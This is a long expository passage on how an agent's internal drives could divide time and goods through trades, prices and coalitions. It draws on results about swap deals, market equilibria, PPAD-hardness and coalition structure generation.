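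The top trading cycles procedure finds the cycle in one round because it uses every drive's first choice at once. Damamme, Beynier and colleagues (2015) point out in *The Power of Swap Deals in Distributed Resource Allocation* that this makes the procedure centralized. They study agents that each hold one item and trade only by swapping in pairs. Such agents can lose a lot of efficiency, but their swaps lead to a Pareto-optimal allocation for one natural class of preferences.

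Side payments can replace the third party. If values are additive, C can buy x from A, A can buy y from B, and B can buy z from C, each for 1.5. Both sides gain from every sale, and each drive ends up with an item worth 2 and as much money as it started with. *Money and the Decentralization of Exchange* (Ostroy and Starr, 1974) studies traders who meet in pairs a limited number of times and must pay for whatever they receive. In general, no decentralized procedure takes every such economy to its market equilibrium, but one exists for economies with money.

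### Types of deal

In 1998, Sandholm sorted deals by what changes hands.

| Deal | What changes hands |
|---|---|
| One-item | One drive passes one item to another |
| Cluster | One drive passes several items to another |
| Swap | Two drives exchange one item each |
| Many-party | Several drives trade, and each passes at most one item to each of the others |

Drives may need any of these, even with side payments. *Negotiating Socially Optimal Allocations of Resources* (Endriss, Maudet and colleagues, 2011) gives an example in which two items must be sold together as a cluster. Drive 1 holds both items and values them at 2 and 3 separately and 7 together. Drive 2 values either one at 3 and both at 8. If drive 1 sells one item, it loses at least 4 and drive 2 gains only 3, so no payment can benefit both. If drive 1 sells both, it loses 7 and drive 2 gains 8, so any payment between 7 and 8 benefits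 both.

As an example of a swap, suppose Rest and Curiosity each hold an hour and can use only one. Each values its own hour at 2 and the other's at 3. If Rest bought Curiosity's hour, Rest would gain 1 and Curiosity would lose 2 before payment, but if they swapped, both would gain 1.

If each drive can use only one item, the three-way cycle requires a deal among all three drives. C gains only 1 from buying x when it already has z, and A loses 1 by selling x, so no price benefits both. No deal between two drives raises the total value above 3, while the cycle raises it to 6.

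Endriss and colleagues prove that a deal combining several of these types can also be the only one that raises the drives' total value, unless it splits into two separate deals between different groups of drives. Suppose a deal among ten drives doesn't split. Every drive values the bundle it would have after the deal at 1, nine of them also value their starting bundle at 1, and all other bundles are worth 0. The total is 9 at the start and 10 after the deal. Another division could reach 10 only if some drives kept their old bundles while the rest took their new ones, and then the deal would split. The drives must therefore make the whole deal in one step.

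Any limit on the size or type of deals will therefore leave some agents stuck, however much time they have.

### Deals of any size

If the drives can make side payments and deals of any size, any sequence of deals that benefit everyone involved eventually reaches the highest total. Endriss and colleagues prove this, as Sandholm had for the reallocation of tasks. Whenever a deal raises the total, side payments can divide the increase equally among the drives. In the earlier example with three drives and five items, moving to the best division raises the total by 12, so each drive can end up 4 better off.

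Each deal raises the total, so the drives never return to an earlier division, and since there are only finitely many divisions, the trading must end. Until the drives reach the best division, a deal that goes straight there is still available, so an early deal can't do lasting harm to the total. Drives that run out of time keep what they have gained. But the theorem assumes that the drives can recognize every possible deal, including the last one. Endriss and colleagues say that finding a suitable deal is a very complex task and may not always be practical. The drives also need enough money to make the payments.

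Without side payments, any sequence of Pareto improvements ends in a Pareto-optimal division, but early deals affect which one. In the five-item example, if drives 1 and 3 first swap one item each, the drives reach a Pareto-optimal division with a total of 31 and stop there. They could have gone straight to another division with a total of 33, but switching to it now would lower drive 3 from 9 to 6, so drive 3 would veto the change.

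### When small deals are enough

Endriss and colleagues prove that one-item deals always lead to the highest total value if values are additive and drives can make side payments. Each sale moves an item to a drive that values it more, so three drives dividing twenty hours can sell each hour at most twice, or forty sales in all. Without payments, one-item gifts are enough if values are additive and each item is worth 0 or 1 to each drive. Drives give the items they have no use for to drives that can use them.

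With complementary values, the drives have to consider larger deals. The table counts the deals open to three drives with twenty hours.

| Most hours that may change hands | Possible deals |
|---|---|
| 1 | 40 |
| 2 | 800 |
| 3 | 9,920 |
| 4 | 87,440 |
| 20 | 3,486,784,400 |

If Curiosity needs four hours for its experiment and has none of them, the drives may have to check all 87,440 deals of up to four hours to find the one that helps. That is still quick, and Endriss and colleagues report a result that reduces the number of deals to check for some kinds of values. Suppose the day is divided into five blocks of four hours, and no drive's value for hours in one block depends on what it holds in another. Then the drives need only deals within a block, and there are 80 of these per block, or 400 in all.

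### How many deals it takes

Small deals are easy to check, but the drives may need a great many of them. In *Extremal Behaviour in Multiagent Contract Negotiation*, Dunne (2011) constructs cases where one-item deals reach the best division only after a very long sequence. In one such case, drive 2 starts with items a, b, c and d.

| Deals so far | Drive 1 holds | Drive 2 holds | Worth to drive 1 | Worth to drive 2 |
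|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | nothing | a, b, c, d | 1 | 0 |
| 1 | a | b, c, d | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | a, c | b, d | 2 | 1 |
| 3 | a, b, c | d | 2 | 2 |
| 4 | b, c | a, d | 3 | 2 |
| 5 | b, c, d | a | 3 | 3 |
| 6 | b, d | a, c | 4 | 3 |
| 7 | a, b, d | c | 4 | 4 |

Both drives get 0 from any division not in the table. Any two rows that aren't next to each other differ by at least two items, so a one-item deal can't skip a row. Drive 1 has to take a, give it back and take it again. With cluster deals, the drives could move a, b and d together in one step.

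For two drives with m items, where m is at least 7, Dunne proves that the shortest route can take at least (77/256) × 2^m − 2 one-item deals. That is 315,390 deals for twenty items and about 330 billion for forty, even though forty transfers are enough to give every item to its final owner. The same bound holds without side payments. Dunne admits that the values in these cases are highly artificial. If adding items to a bundle never lowers its value to a drive, the bound is somewhat lower but still exponential.

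Dunne also reports that it is NP-hard to decide whether such a route exists, even for two drives that are never worse off with more items. In some cases, k drives could finish with a single deal, but they need exponentially many if each deal is limited to k − 1 drives, and they can't finish at all if the limit is k − 2.

Endriss and Maudet also studied the length of these sequences. When the drives allow deals of any size and use side payments, they never return to an earlier division, so three drives dividing twenty hours make at most 3^20 − 1 = 3,486,784,400 deals. Without side payments, every deal raises the value of at least one drive's bundle and lowers none. Each drive has 2^20 possible bundles, so the value of its bundle can rise at most 1,048,575 times, and the three drives make at most 3,145,725 deals.

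The drives could instead make fewer, larger deals, but they would have to search for them. Suppose they propose divisions at random, accept any that raises the total, and can make side payments. If no two divisions tie, they accept fewer than 23 proposals on average before they reach the best division, even from the worst start, but they need about 3.5 billion proposals on average to find it. If the agent stops after a million proposals, typically only about 3,500 divisions are better than the one it holds, although these could be much better if a few divisions are worth far more than the rest.

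### Trading in pairs when goods are divisible

Drives may also trade things that can be divided into any amount, such as money or effort. An allocation is pairwise optimal if no two drives can improve on it by trading with each other. *Bilateral Trading, Processes, Pairwise Optimality, and Pareto Optimality* (Feldman, 1973) studies how trade in pairs reaches such an allocation and when the result is also Pareto-optimal. Starr and Goldman (1982) extended the question to groups of any size and found that trade in small groups is generally enough to reach Pareto optimality if the traders' holdings overlap sufficiently.

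Overlap matters because two drives can trade only if each has something the other wants. Even if x, y and z were divisible, A and B couldn't trade, since A has only x and B doesn't value it. But if every drive also had plenty of a fourth good that they all valued, they could use it as money. When trade stopped, the drives that valued each of the other goods most, measured in the fourth good, would have it, so no larger group could improve on the result.

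Ghosal and Porter (2010), in *Decentralized Exchange, Out-of-Equilibrium Dynamics and Convergence to Efficiency*, prove that random trade in pairs approaches a Pareto-optimal allocation under these conditions:

- Utilities are smooth, so each drive has a definite rate at which it would exchange a little of one good for another.
- No drive that has some of every good would trade away the last of any of them.
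- One drive starts with some of every good, and the others start with some of at least one.

If two drives have different exchange rates, they can both gain from a small trade at a rate in between. Once no pair can gain from a trade, all the drives have the same rates, so no larger group can improve on the allocation either.

In simulations with 25 to 100 agents and four to seven goods, each agent proposed one random trade per round to a random partner, who accepted if it gained. The gap between total utility and its final level halved roughly every 300 rounds. Adding agents hardly changed the number of rounds, so the total number of proposals grew roughly in proportion to the number of agents. Trade was slower when every agent had to deal through one central agent, which could matter for drives that interact only through a shared channel.

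Small trades can also stall when the agents' utilities aren't smooth. Ghosal and Porter adapt economist Herbert Scarf's example of three agents that each hold one unit of a different good. Each needs equal amounts of its own good and one other. The first needs the second's good, the second needs the third's, and the third needs the first's. If each gives half a unit of its good to the agent that needs it, every agent's utility rises from 0 to 0.5. But no two can trade so that both gain, so agents that trade only in pairs and insist on gaining every time never start.

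Ghosal and Porter let agents occasionally accept a small loss so that trade can start. In their simulations, more frequent mistakes of this kind raised total utility faster at first but left it slightly lower in the long run. In Scarf's example, a rule that allows a drive to break even is enough, because the second drive could accept some of the first's good without any change in its own utility, then trade it to the third. In the opening example, however, B's utility must fall from 1 to 0 before B can trade x to C for z and reach 2, so B has to look ahead and waive its veto.

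### Axtell's case for decentralized exchange

In *The Complexity of Exchange*, Axtell (1999) proposes that markets work through many separate trades between pairs of agents, which together compute a Pareto-optimal allocation. He proves that this takes polynomial time. The number of trades is proportional to A × N², where A is the number of agents and N the number of goods, so doubling the number of goods quadruples the number of trades. Economists often picture a market as if an auctioneer found a single set of prices at which supply equals demand for every good. Axtell argues that this is unrealistic because the known methods for calculating such prices take more than polynomial time.

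This result is about the standard market model, where goods are divisible and trade in pairs can reach a Pareto-optimal allocation. It doesn't extend to drives with indivisible items, since two drives may have to solve a subset-sum problem to find even one trade. It also compares two different goals, since the auctioneer must find prices that clear every market at once, while Axtell's traders can stop at any Pareto-optimal allocation. A central planner with the same freedom would also have an easier job. For example, if every drive's values are additive, the linear program for lotteries finds a Pareto-optimal allocation of divisible goods in polynomial time.

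Ghosal and Porter object that Axtell assumes each trading group has a lot of information, because the model directly calculates a Pareto-optimal outcome for the group. They add that he seems to sidestep how group members find each other. A hundred drives can form 4,950 pairs, 161,700 groups of three and about 75 million groups of five, so the search for partners takes a lot of computation if drives need large groups. Cooperative agents can reduce this computation by sharing partial results. *K-Swaps* describes an algorithm that lets a team of agents find task exchanges that lower the team's total cost, and each agent typically sends only a small part of its calculations. Those agents all want the team's cost to fall, whereas drives that can veto trades would also need side payments.

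The published version, Axtell (2005), allows trade within temporary groups as well as pairs, and lists the drawbacks of decentralized exchange. Different traders pay different prices for the same good, and the process changes how wealth is distributed. The result depends on the order of trades and may lie outside the core, the set of outcomes in which no group could have done better by trading only among themselves.

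Trading a single hour shows all of these effects. Suppose Rest holds an hour that is worth nothing to it, 3 to Curiosity and 5 to a third drive, Ambition. Rest meets Curiosity first and sells it the hour for 1.5, and Curiosity then resells it to Ambition for 4. Rest gains 1.5, Curiosity 2.5 and Ambition 1. This outcome is outside the core because Rest and Ambition could have shared a gain of 5 without Curiosity. If Rest had met Ambition first and sold it the hour for 4, Curiosity would have gained nothing.

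Ambition gets the hour in both cases, but the order of trades can also change which drive gets which goods, as it did in the five-item example. For divisible goods and additive values, Van Rossum and Dollevoet's theorem implies that each Pareto-optimal allocation maximizes some weighted sum of the drives' utilities. Two agents with the same drives and starting goods could therefore end up with different weights because their drives traded in a different order.

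## Can prices do the searching?

The three drives that could gain only from a three-way cycle could also have found it with a price list. If x, y and z cost 1 each, A sells x and buys y, B sells y and buys z, and C sells z and buys x. Each drive needs only its own values and the prices, so none has to find partners or check combinations of deals.

A price list is a market equilibrium, or Walrasian equilibrium, if each drive can buy its favorite bundle among those it can afford and the purchases add up to what is available. When the drives pay by selling what they hold, the result passes the veto rule, because a drive can always buy back what it started with. If every drive always wants more of something, the prices also prove that the result is Pareto-optimal, much as supporting prices did for total value.

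Economists use two versions of this model. In the exchange model, which Kenneth Arrow and Gérard Debreu analyzed in 1954, traders get their budgets by selling their holdings. In the fixed-budget model, buyers start with fixed sums of money and a separate seller owns the goods. Chen and Teng (2009) trace this second version to Irving Fisher's 1891 doctoral thesis in *Spending is not Easier than Trading*.

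Suppose Rest holds the morning hour, Curiosity holds the evening hour, and they can split the hours into any fractions. Rest values the morning at 1 and the evening at 3, and Curiosity the reverse. If the evening costs twice as much as the morning, Curiosity can afford two mornings and Rest only half an evening, so the market doesn't clear. At equal prices, each buys the other's hour and the market clears.

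Equal fixed budgets would give the same result. But if Rest had started with both hours, which it values at 4, equal budgets would leave it with only the evening, which it values at 3, and it would object. Drives with vetoes therefore need the exchange model, or budgets that reflect what their holdings are worth.

### Adjusting prices by trial and error

The drives could start with any prices, then raise the price of each over-demanded good and lower the others. This works if the goods are substitutes in the sense defined earlier, which economists call gross substitutes. Chen, Paparas and Yannakakis (2017), in *The Complexity of Non-Monotone Markets*, credit Arrow and colleagues with proving in 1959 that continuous adjustment then reaches an equilibrium. In 2005, Codenotti and colleagues showed that a step-by-step version gets close to one in polynomial time.

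The procedure can go wrong when goods are complements. In Herbert Scarf's example from the last section, three agents each hold one unit of a different good and need equal amounts of their own good and the next one. Equal prices clear the market. Suppose instead that good 2 costs 2 and the others cost 1.

| | Good 1 | Good 2 | Good 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Price | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| Agent 1 wants | 1/3 | 1/3 | 0 |
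| Agent 2 wants | 0 | 2/3 | 2/3 |
| Agent 3 wants | 1/2 | 0 | 1/2 |
| Total demand for one unit | 5/6 | 1 | 7/6 |

Only good 2 has the wrong price, but its market balances, so the procedure leaves that price unchanged and adjusts the other two. Scarf showed in 1960 that prices in this economy can cycle forever.

A higher price can increase demand for the same good. If goods 1, 2 and 3 cost 4, 1 and 1, the agents want 1.3 units of good 2. If its price doubles to 2, they want 1.33 units, because agent 2, who owns it, is now richer. Chen, Paparas and Yannakakis call a market non-monotone if, at some prices, raising the price of a good that isn't in surplus increases demand for it.

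### A solution that exists but is hard to find

Arrow and Debreu proved that an equilibrium exists under mild conditions, but their proof doesn't give a fast way to find one. NP-hardness is a poor measure of how hard the search is, because the answer to "is there an equilibrium?" is always yes. Christos Papadimitriou defined the class PPAD for search problems of this kind.

Suppose each room in a building has at most one door in and one door out, and the starting room has no door in. Someone who keeps walking can't return to an earlier room, since they have already used its only entrance, so they must eventually reach a room with no door out. But the route may pass through 2^60 rooms, and a short rule that gives the doors of any room isn't enough to tell where the route ends.

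A problem is PPAD-hard if a fast method for it would give a fast method for every problem in PPAD, and PPAD-complete if it is also in PPAD. In a Nash equilibrium of a two-player game, neither player gains by changing strategy alone, and finding such an equilibrium is PPAD-complete. Most researchers doubt that fast methods exist for PPAD-complete problems, but nobody has shown that P ≠ NP would rule them out, so the evidence is weaker than for NP-hard problems.

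The difficulty of finding equilibrium prices for divisible goods depends on what the drives want.

| Values | Exchange model | Fixed budgets |
|---|---|---|
| Linear: a fixed value for each unit of each good | Polynomial | Polynomial |
| Smooth, substitution of at least 0.5% | Polynomial | Polynomial |
| Smooth, substitution below 0.5% | PPAD-complete | Polynomial |
| Leontief: goods useful only in fixed proportions | PPAD-complete | Polynomial |
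| Separate for each good, with returns that fall in steps | PPAD-complete | PPAD-complete |

The substitution figure is how much a drive cuts its use of one good relative to another when the first good's relative price rises by 1%. The figure is constant for the standard family of utility functions considered here. The hardness results concern approximate equilibria, and some of the fast methods are also approximate.

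Fixed budgets make the middle rows easier because a higher price no longer makes any buyer richer. In the last row, a drive's value for one good doesn't depend on how much it has of the others. Rest might value each of its first two hours of quiet at 3 and each later hour at 1, which gives quiet two steps in value. Chen, Dai and colleagues (2009), in *Settling the Complexity of Arrow-Debreu Equilibria in Markets with Additively Separable Utilities*, proved that two steps per good are enough to make finding an equilibrium hard, even if each trader starts with at most 23 goods and wants at most 23.

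Their proof turns a two-player game into a market. It starts with traders who each own one good, which they value at 2 per unit, and value one other good at 1 per unit. If a good cost more than twice as much as another, even its owners would sell it to buy the cheaper one, so it would have no buyers. If the cheapest good costs 1, every price must therefore lie between 1 and 2. The amount above 1 can then represent a probability in the game, and extra traders with small holdings shift the prices so that the probabilities form a Nash equilibrium.

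For a game with ten moves per player, this construction needs 22 goods and 462 traders, not counting the extra traders. Chen and Teng used a similar one for fixed budgets.

These results overstate how much computation it takes to find a Pareto improvement. In every row of the table, a weighted average of two bundles is worth at least the same weighted average of their values. Drives that pool their values can therefore maximize their total utility in polynomial time, while leaving each drive at least as well off as it is now. The result is Pareto-optimal, and no drive would veto it. Equilibrium prices also determine how the drives share the gains, and this extra requirement makes them hard to find. Axtell's case against a central auctioneer concerns this harder task.

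### Few drives and many goods

A mind may have only a few drives and thousands of things to divide. Echenique and Wierman (2012), in *Finding a Walrasian Equilibrium is Easy for a Fixed Number of Agents*, studied this case in the exchange model. For any fixed number of agents, they claim a method that finds an approximate equilibrium in time polynomial in the number of goods and in 1/ε, where ε is the permitted error. Supply equals demand exactly, and each agent's spending differs from its income by less than ε. The theorem requires these conditions:

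- Some of every good is available.
- Each utility function is smooth and always rises with more of any good.
- Each utility function is concave, so a mixture of two bundles is worth at least the corresponding mixture of their values.
- An agent prefers any bundle with some of every good to any bundle that lacks one.
- Utilities stay between 0 and 1 for every possible division.

Concavity allows smooth complements but rules out Curiosity's four-hour experiment. Two hours of the experiment are worth nothing, whereas concavity would make them worth at least half as much as all four.

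The method gives each drive a weight and finds the division of goods that maximizes the weighted sum of utilities. Each good's marginal value in that division gives its price. A drive may not be able to afford its share at those prices, so the method calculates the transfer each drive would need and searches for weights that make all the transfers zero.

Suppose Rest starts with the whole morning and half the evening, and Curiosity starts with the other half of the evening. Rest's utility from amounts m of the morning and e of the evening is ln m + 3 ln e, and Curiosity's is 3 ln m + ln e. Logarithms violate the last condition but keep the arithmetic short. We can scale prices so that the two hours together cost 1.

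| Weight on Rest | Morning price | Evening price | Rest's holdings are worth | Rest's share costs | Transfer to Rest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.75 | 0.5 | −0.25 |
| 0.7 | 0.4 | 0.6 | 0.7 | 0.7 | 0 |
| 0.9 | 0.3 | 0.7 | 0.65 | 0.9 | +0.25 |

At equilibrium, Rest has a weight of 0.7, sells about 56% of the morning, and buys another 37.5% of the evening. The method computes the division first and derives the prices from it, so it still needs a central calculation that uses every drive's utility function.

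Adding goods makes each maximization take longer but doesn't change the number of weights to try. The number of drives has a much larger effect. The table uses the grid that Echenique and Wierman specify, with utilities that span the full range from 0 to 1 and an error of 0.01. It assumes that each maximization takes one millisecond.

| Drives | Lists of weights | Time to try them all |
|---|---|---|
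| 2 | 101 | 0.1 seconds |
| 3 | 1.3 million | 21 minutes |
| 4 | 89 billion | 2.8 years |
| 5 | 18 quadrillion | 567,000 years |

In the worst case, the search has to try every point on the price grid. Echenique and Wierman suggest following a path through the grid instead, and cite some evidence that such methods finish quickly in practice. Their time bound stays polynomial in the number of goods l as long as the number of agents grows no faster than log l / log log l, which is only about 5 for a million goods. Having many drives of a few types makes the problem no harder if every type has the same number of copies. For example, thirty copies each of three drives have the same equilibrium prices as the three alone.

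The grid may also be too coarse for some drives. The proof uses a lemma that limits how quickly transfers change with the weights. For two drives, the lemma implies that the transfers never change by more than the weights do. Suppose two drives each start with half a unit of a single good and value an amount x at x − 0.05x². With equal weights, there are no transfers. With weights of 0.52 and 0.48, the first drive gets 0.88 units and needs a transfer of 0.18, nine times the change in its weight. The lemma therefore fails when values are close to linear, and the search needs a finer grid.

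Other work supports the general conclusion when the number of agents is fixed. In 2002, Deng and colleagues found a polynomial-time method for computing equilibria with linear values. *Market Equilibria in Polynomial Time for Fixed Number of Goods or Agents*, by Devanur and Kannan, gives one for values that add up across goods, where the marginal value of each good falls in steps. Finding an equilibrium with such values is PPAD-complete when the number of agents can grow.

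### Items that can't be split

With indivisible items, equilibrium prices may not exist. Suppose Curiosity needs both hours for an experiment worth 3, while Rest wants only one hour and values either at 2. The best division gives Curiosity both. To keep Rest from wanting one, each hour must cost at least 2, but Curiosity won't pay 4 for an experiment worth 3.

Equilibrium prices exist exactly when the linear program that solvers use to bound the best total has a best solution in whole numbers. This program can accept fractions of offers. Here it gives half of the experiment to Curiosity and half of each hour to Rest, for a total of 1.5 + 2 = 3.5. The best real division is worth 3, so no equilibrium prices exist.

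Roughgarden and Talgam-Cohen, in *Why Prices Need Algorithms*, use this fact to connect prices to winner determination. They compare it with the demand problem, where a single drive has to find its best bundle at given prices. Suppose that equilibrium prices exist for every market with a certain kind of values. The argument has three steps:

1. The linear program always has a whole-number solution, so solving it gives the best total.
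2. The program has an equivalent form with one price per item and one gain per drive, but a huge number of constraints.
3. A standard method can solve that form without listing the constraints if it can ask each drive for its best bundle at various prices, and it needs only polynomially many such questions.

If every market with a given kind of values has equilibrium prices, winner determination is no harder than the demand problem for those values, apart from polynomial factors. So if winner determination is harder than that for some kind of values, some markets with those values have no equilibrium prices.

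Capped sums, like those in the knapsack example, are one such case. With small whole-number values, a drive can find its best bundle quickly, but winner determination among many drives is still NP-hard. So unless P = NP, some market with capped values has no equilibrium prices. The same is true when drives get bonuses for holding certain pairs of items.

More detailed prices help only to a limited extent. If each drive wants at most two items, giving each drive its own list, with a price for every item and every pair, always works. For twenty items, each list has 210 prices. Under an assumption slightly stronger than P ≠ NP, a single such list shared by all drives can fail. Roughgarden and Talgam-Cohen argue that any short kind of price list guaranteed to work for new kinds of values would probably require a new fast algorithm for winner determination. Deligkas, Melissourgos and Spirakis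 prove in *Walrasian Equilibria in Markets with Small Demands* that even deciding whether any ordinary item prices work is NP-hard when each agent wants at most two items and has diminishing returns.

Prices do work for indivisible items that are gross substitutes. Equilibrium prices then always exist, and *Computing Walrasian Equilibria* (Wong, 2017) gives a method that finds them using only the total demand at a series of price lists. The number of price lists needed grows roughly in proportion to the number of items.

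Even the right prices may not determine which division the drives choose. If an hour is worth 3 to Rest and 2 to Curiosity, the lowest equilibrium price is 2. At that price, Curiosity is indifferent between buying the hour and going without, and if it tries to buy, both drives will try to buy the same hour. In *Do Prices Coordinate Markets?*, Hsu, Morgenstern and colleagues (2016) point out that the lowest equilibrium prices always create ties, so buyers may still have to coordinate.

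### Prices that make choosing difficult

Tight budgets can also prevent equilibrium prices from existing. If two agents each value an item at 10 but have only 5 to spend, both want it at any price up to 5 and neither can afford it above that. Bossaerts, Ioannidis and colleagues (2026), in *How Computational Complexity Can Restore General Equilibrium in Markets with Indivisible Goods*, propose that markets with several items can still settle if the agents find it hard to choose the best bundle. They call this a Complexity Compensating Equilibrium.

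In one example, identical agents value a holiday at 1,200, a bike at 2,400 and a camera at 3,000. There are two of each item for every three agents, so the market clears if a third of the agents buy each possible pair. In an ordinary equilibrium, every pair must be equally good, so each item must sell for the same amount below its value. An agent with a budget of 2,800 can afford the bike and camera only if that discount is at least 1,300. The holiday's price would then be negative, so there is no ordinary equilibrium.

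The market can clear at prices of 400, 1,200 and 1,600 if the agents search with different amounts of effort.

| Search method | Buys | Spends | Value plus remaining money |
|---|---|---|---|
| Take the items with the most value per unit of price first | Holiday, bike | 1,600 | 4,800 |
| Also try starting with each single item | Camera, holiday | 2,000 | 5,000 |
| Also try starting with each pair | Camera, bike | 2,800 | 5,400 |

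If a third of the agents use each method, together they buy all the items. Every item still goes to an agent that values it, so the total value doesn't fall, but agents using the lazier methods lose out to the others. If drives value items differently, a poor choice could also send items to drives that value them less.

Bossaerts and colleagues predict that prices will settle where it is hardest to tell whether a better bundle exists. For each price list, they compare the budget with the total price of all the items, and the value of the best affordable bundle with the total value of all the items. They then identify the narrow band where a better bundle goes from almost always existing to almost never existing.

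In ten laboratory sessions, 180 people traded three assets to test the prediction. Sellers had no use for the assets, and all buyers had the same valuations. Buyers ended up with a pair of different assets about 69% of the time, and the three pairs were almost equally common. Estimated long-run prices fell in or near the difficult band in every session. In half the sessions, buyers had enough cash for an ordinary equilibrium, in which every pair would earn them the same, but buyers of the two most valuable assets still earned the most. With one set of values, they averaged £5.44, compared with £4.42 for buyers of the least valuable pair.

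The results don't show that hard calculation caused the differences. The most valuable pair was unaffordable at 57% of trades, so buyers needed luck or quick reactions to get it. Three assets allow only eight bundles, which a person can check in a minute or two if prices don't change. Bossaerts and colleagues note that with fixed values the choice may not be NP-hard. They also don't prove that their equilibrium exists, which would require a theory of how people decide how much effort to put in.

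## How hard is it to choose partners and divide the gains?

Without prices to coordinate them, the drives must decide for themselves which of them will act together and how to share what they gain.

A coalition is a group of drives that acts jointly, and a coalition structure is a division of all the drives into coalitions. Three drives have five possible structures. They can all act together, all act alone, or split into a cooperating pair and a single drive, which can happen in three ways.

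Drives that are short of time may do better in smaller groups than in one big coalition, because a bigger coalition has a harder joint problem to solve. The big coalition could copy whatever the smaller groups would have done, but as Sandholm, Larson and colleagues (1999) point out in *Coalition structure generation with worst case guarantees*, coordinating it takes effort.

### Searching the coalition structures

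We can count the structures by adding one drive at a time. Four drives have 15 structures: one with a single coalition, seven with two coalitions, six with three and one with four. A fifth drive can join any existing coalition or stay alone, so the total for five drives is 1 × 2 + 7 × 3 + 6 × 4 + 1 × 5 = 52.

| Drives | Coalitions | Coalition structures | Structures to check for a guarantee |
|---|---|---|---|
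| 3 | 7 | 5 | 4 |
| 5 | 31 | 52 | 16 |
| 10 | 1,023 | 115,975 | 512 |
| 20 | 1,048,575 | 52 trillion | 524,288 |

The last column comes from a theorem by Sandholm and colleagues. The theorem assumes that each coalition has a non-negative value in money, which its members can divide as they like through side payments. The value of a structure is the sum of its coalitions' values.

The structures form levels according to how many coalitions they contain. The bottom level has only the single coalition of all drives, and the next has every split into two coalitions. For a drives, these two levels contain 2^(a−1) structures, and every possible coalition appears in at least one of them. The best structure overall has at most a coalitions, and none of them is worth more than the best structure in these two levels. Searching the two levels therefore guarantees at least 1/a of the best total.

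No search of fewer structures can guarantee any share, because it would miss at least one coalition, and that coalition could be worth far more than everything else. Drives that start alone and merge step by step check the coalition of all the drives last, so they have no guarantee until they have checked every structure.

The guarantee of 1/a is weak. Suppose each of four drives is worth 1 alone and every larger coalition is worth 0. The best structure in the two lowest levels has one drive alone and the other three together, for a total of 1, while all four acting alone would total 4. If the drives start out acting alone, they already have that 4, so no side payments could make them all accept the structure worth 1.

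If the search also checks the structure where every drive acts alone, the guarantee doubles. The structure it chooses is then worth at least as much in total as acting alone, so the drives can use side payments to make sure none of them loses. With ten drives, checking 513 structures guarantees at least a fifth of the best total. Also checking the next two levels from the top raises the count to 1,308, about 1% of all structures, and the guarantee to a third.

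Drives that know each coalition's value separately can find the best coalition structure exactly without checking every structure. The problem is winner determination with drives in place of items, so the method for sharing out a small number of items also works here, taking about 3^a steps, where a is the number of drives. If the drives list only some coalitions and the rest are worth 0, the problem is NP-complete, again by a reduction from set packing.

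Taguelmimt, Aknine and colleagues timed an improved version of this method in *Faster Optimal Coalition Structure Generation via Offline Coalition Selection and Graph-Based Search* (2024). It took 1.7 seconds for 20 agents and 3,390 seconds for 27. An agent with five or ten drives could therefore find the best structure almost instantly if it knew what every coalition was worth.

### What could each coalition achieve?

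With few drives, most of the computation goes into finding the coalitions' values. To learn what Rest, Curiosity and Ambition could achieve together, an agent may have to find the best way to divide hundreds of hours among them, which is a winner determination problem. Five drives can form 31 coalitions, and the agent may have to solve such a problem for each.

Most research on coalitions leaves out the work of finding how much each coalition would gain. In *Complexity of Determining Nonemptiness of the Core*, Conitzer and Sandholm assume the coalitions have already solved their optimization problems. Their example is a group of trucking companies that could save money by pooling trucks and deliveries. Finding out how much a given group would save requires planning its routes, which is itself a hard problem.

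The drives can avoid evaluating the same coalition twice. If each of five drives evaluates every coalition it belongs to, they do 80 calculations for only 31 coalitions. *From Necklaces to Coalitions* (Payne and Riley, 2026) gives a method for dividing the work without any messages between the drives. If the five drives are placed in a circle, every coalition except the one containing all five follows one of six patterns, such as "a drive and its right-hand neighbour". Each drive applies every pattern starting from its own position, which gives it six coalitions to evaluate, and one drive also evaluates the coalition of all five.

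Each drive evaluates only the coalitions it belongs to. Payne and Riley want this because a self-interested agent has no reason to carefully evaluate a group it will never join, and may even misreport the group's value. Honest drives wouldn't misreport, but they might still know more about their own projects than about other drives'.

All these methods assume that a coalition's value doesn't depend on what the other drives do. Sandholm and colleagues note that this fails when groups share resources. One agent's drives share the same body and the same day, so if Rest and Ambition use the evening together, Curiosity can't use it. Each coalition then needs a separate value for each way the remaining drives can group themselves. Five drives require 151 values instead of 31, and ten drives require 562,595 instead of 1,023.

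### Which divisions are stable?

Even the best structure may not last if some drives could do better by leaving it. An outcome is in the core if no group of drives could do better by leaving. *Complexity of constructing solutions in the core based on synergies among coalitions* (Conitzer and Sandholm, 2006) gives an example with three agents where the core is empty.

| Pair | Worth to x | Worth to y | Worth to z |
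|---|---|---|---|
| x and y | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| y and z | 0 | 2 | 1 |
| x and z | 1 | 0 | 2 |

An agent left alone gets 0, and all three together can do no better than one pair and one agent alone. If x and y cooperate, y would rather have z as a partner, and z would rather have any partner than none. Then z prefers x, and x in turn prefers y, so the agents can keep changing partners forever. Side payments don't prevent this. Each pair can earn 3 on its own, so the two agents in every pair must together receive at least 3, or they will leave. That requires a total of 4.5, but the three agents have only 3 to share.

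The veto rule prevents this cycle. Suppose x, y and z are drives that start alone. If x and y form a pair, neither loses and z stays at 0, so no drive objects. If y then tries to leave x for z, x vetoes the change because it would fall from 2 to 0. The agent keeps whichever pair formed first. The core therefore matters mainly for agents whose drives can make and break agreements without the others' consent.

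For such agents, Conitzer and Sandholm studied how hard it is to tell whether the core is empty. They described each game by listing only the coalitions that can achieve more together than their parts could separately. Checking whether a proposed outcome is in the core is then quick, because it only requires comparing the outcome with each listed coalition, but deciding whether any such outcome exists is harder.

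| Who can make side payments | General case | If the drives know what they can achieve all together |
|---|---|---|
| Every coalition | NP-complete | Polynomial |
| No coalition | NP-complete | Polynomial |
| Only the coalition of all the drives | NP-complete | NP-complete |

Their proof for the first row can be illustrated with eight drives. Suppose certain groups of three among the first six drives can earn 3 each. The other two drives, X and Y, can earn 12 together, and the first six can also earn 12 with X alone or with Y alone. If two of the groups of three cover all six drives, the total is 18. The six can then get 1 each, and X and Y can get 6 each, so no group gains by leaving. If no two groups of three cover all six, the total is at most 15, which is too little for a stable division. Each of the three groups that can earn 12 must receive at least 12, and each drive belongs to exactly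 two of these groups, so the total must be at least 36/2 = 18. With more drives, deciding whether some of the groups of three cover every drive except X and Y without overlapping is the exact cover problem.

The only hard step in this example is computing the highest total. Given that total, a linear program can determine whether some division gives every coalition at least what it could earn on its own.

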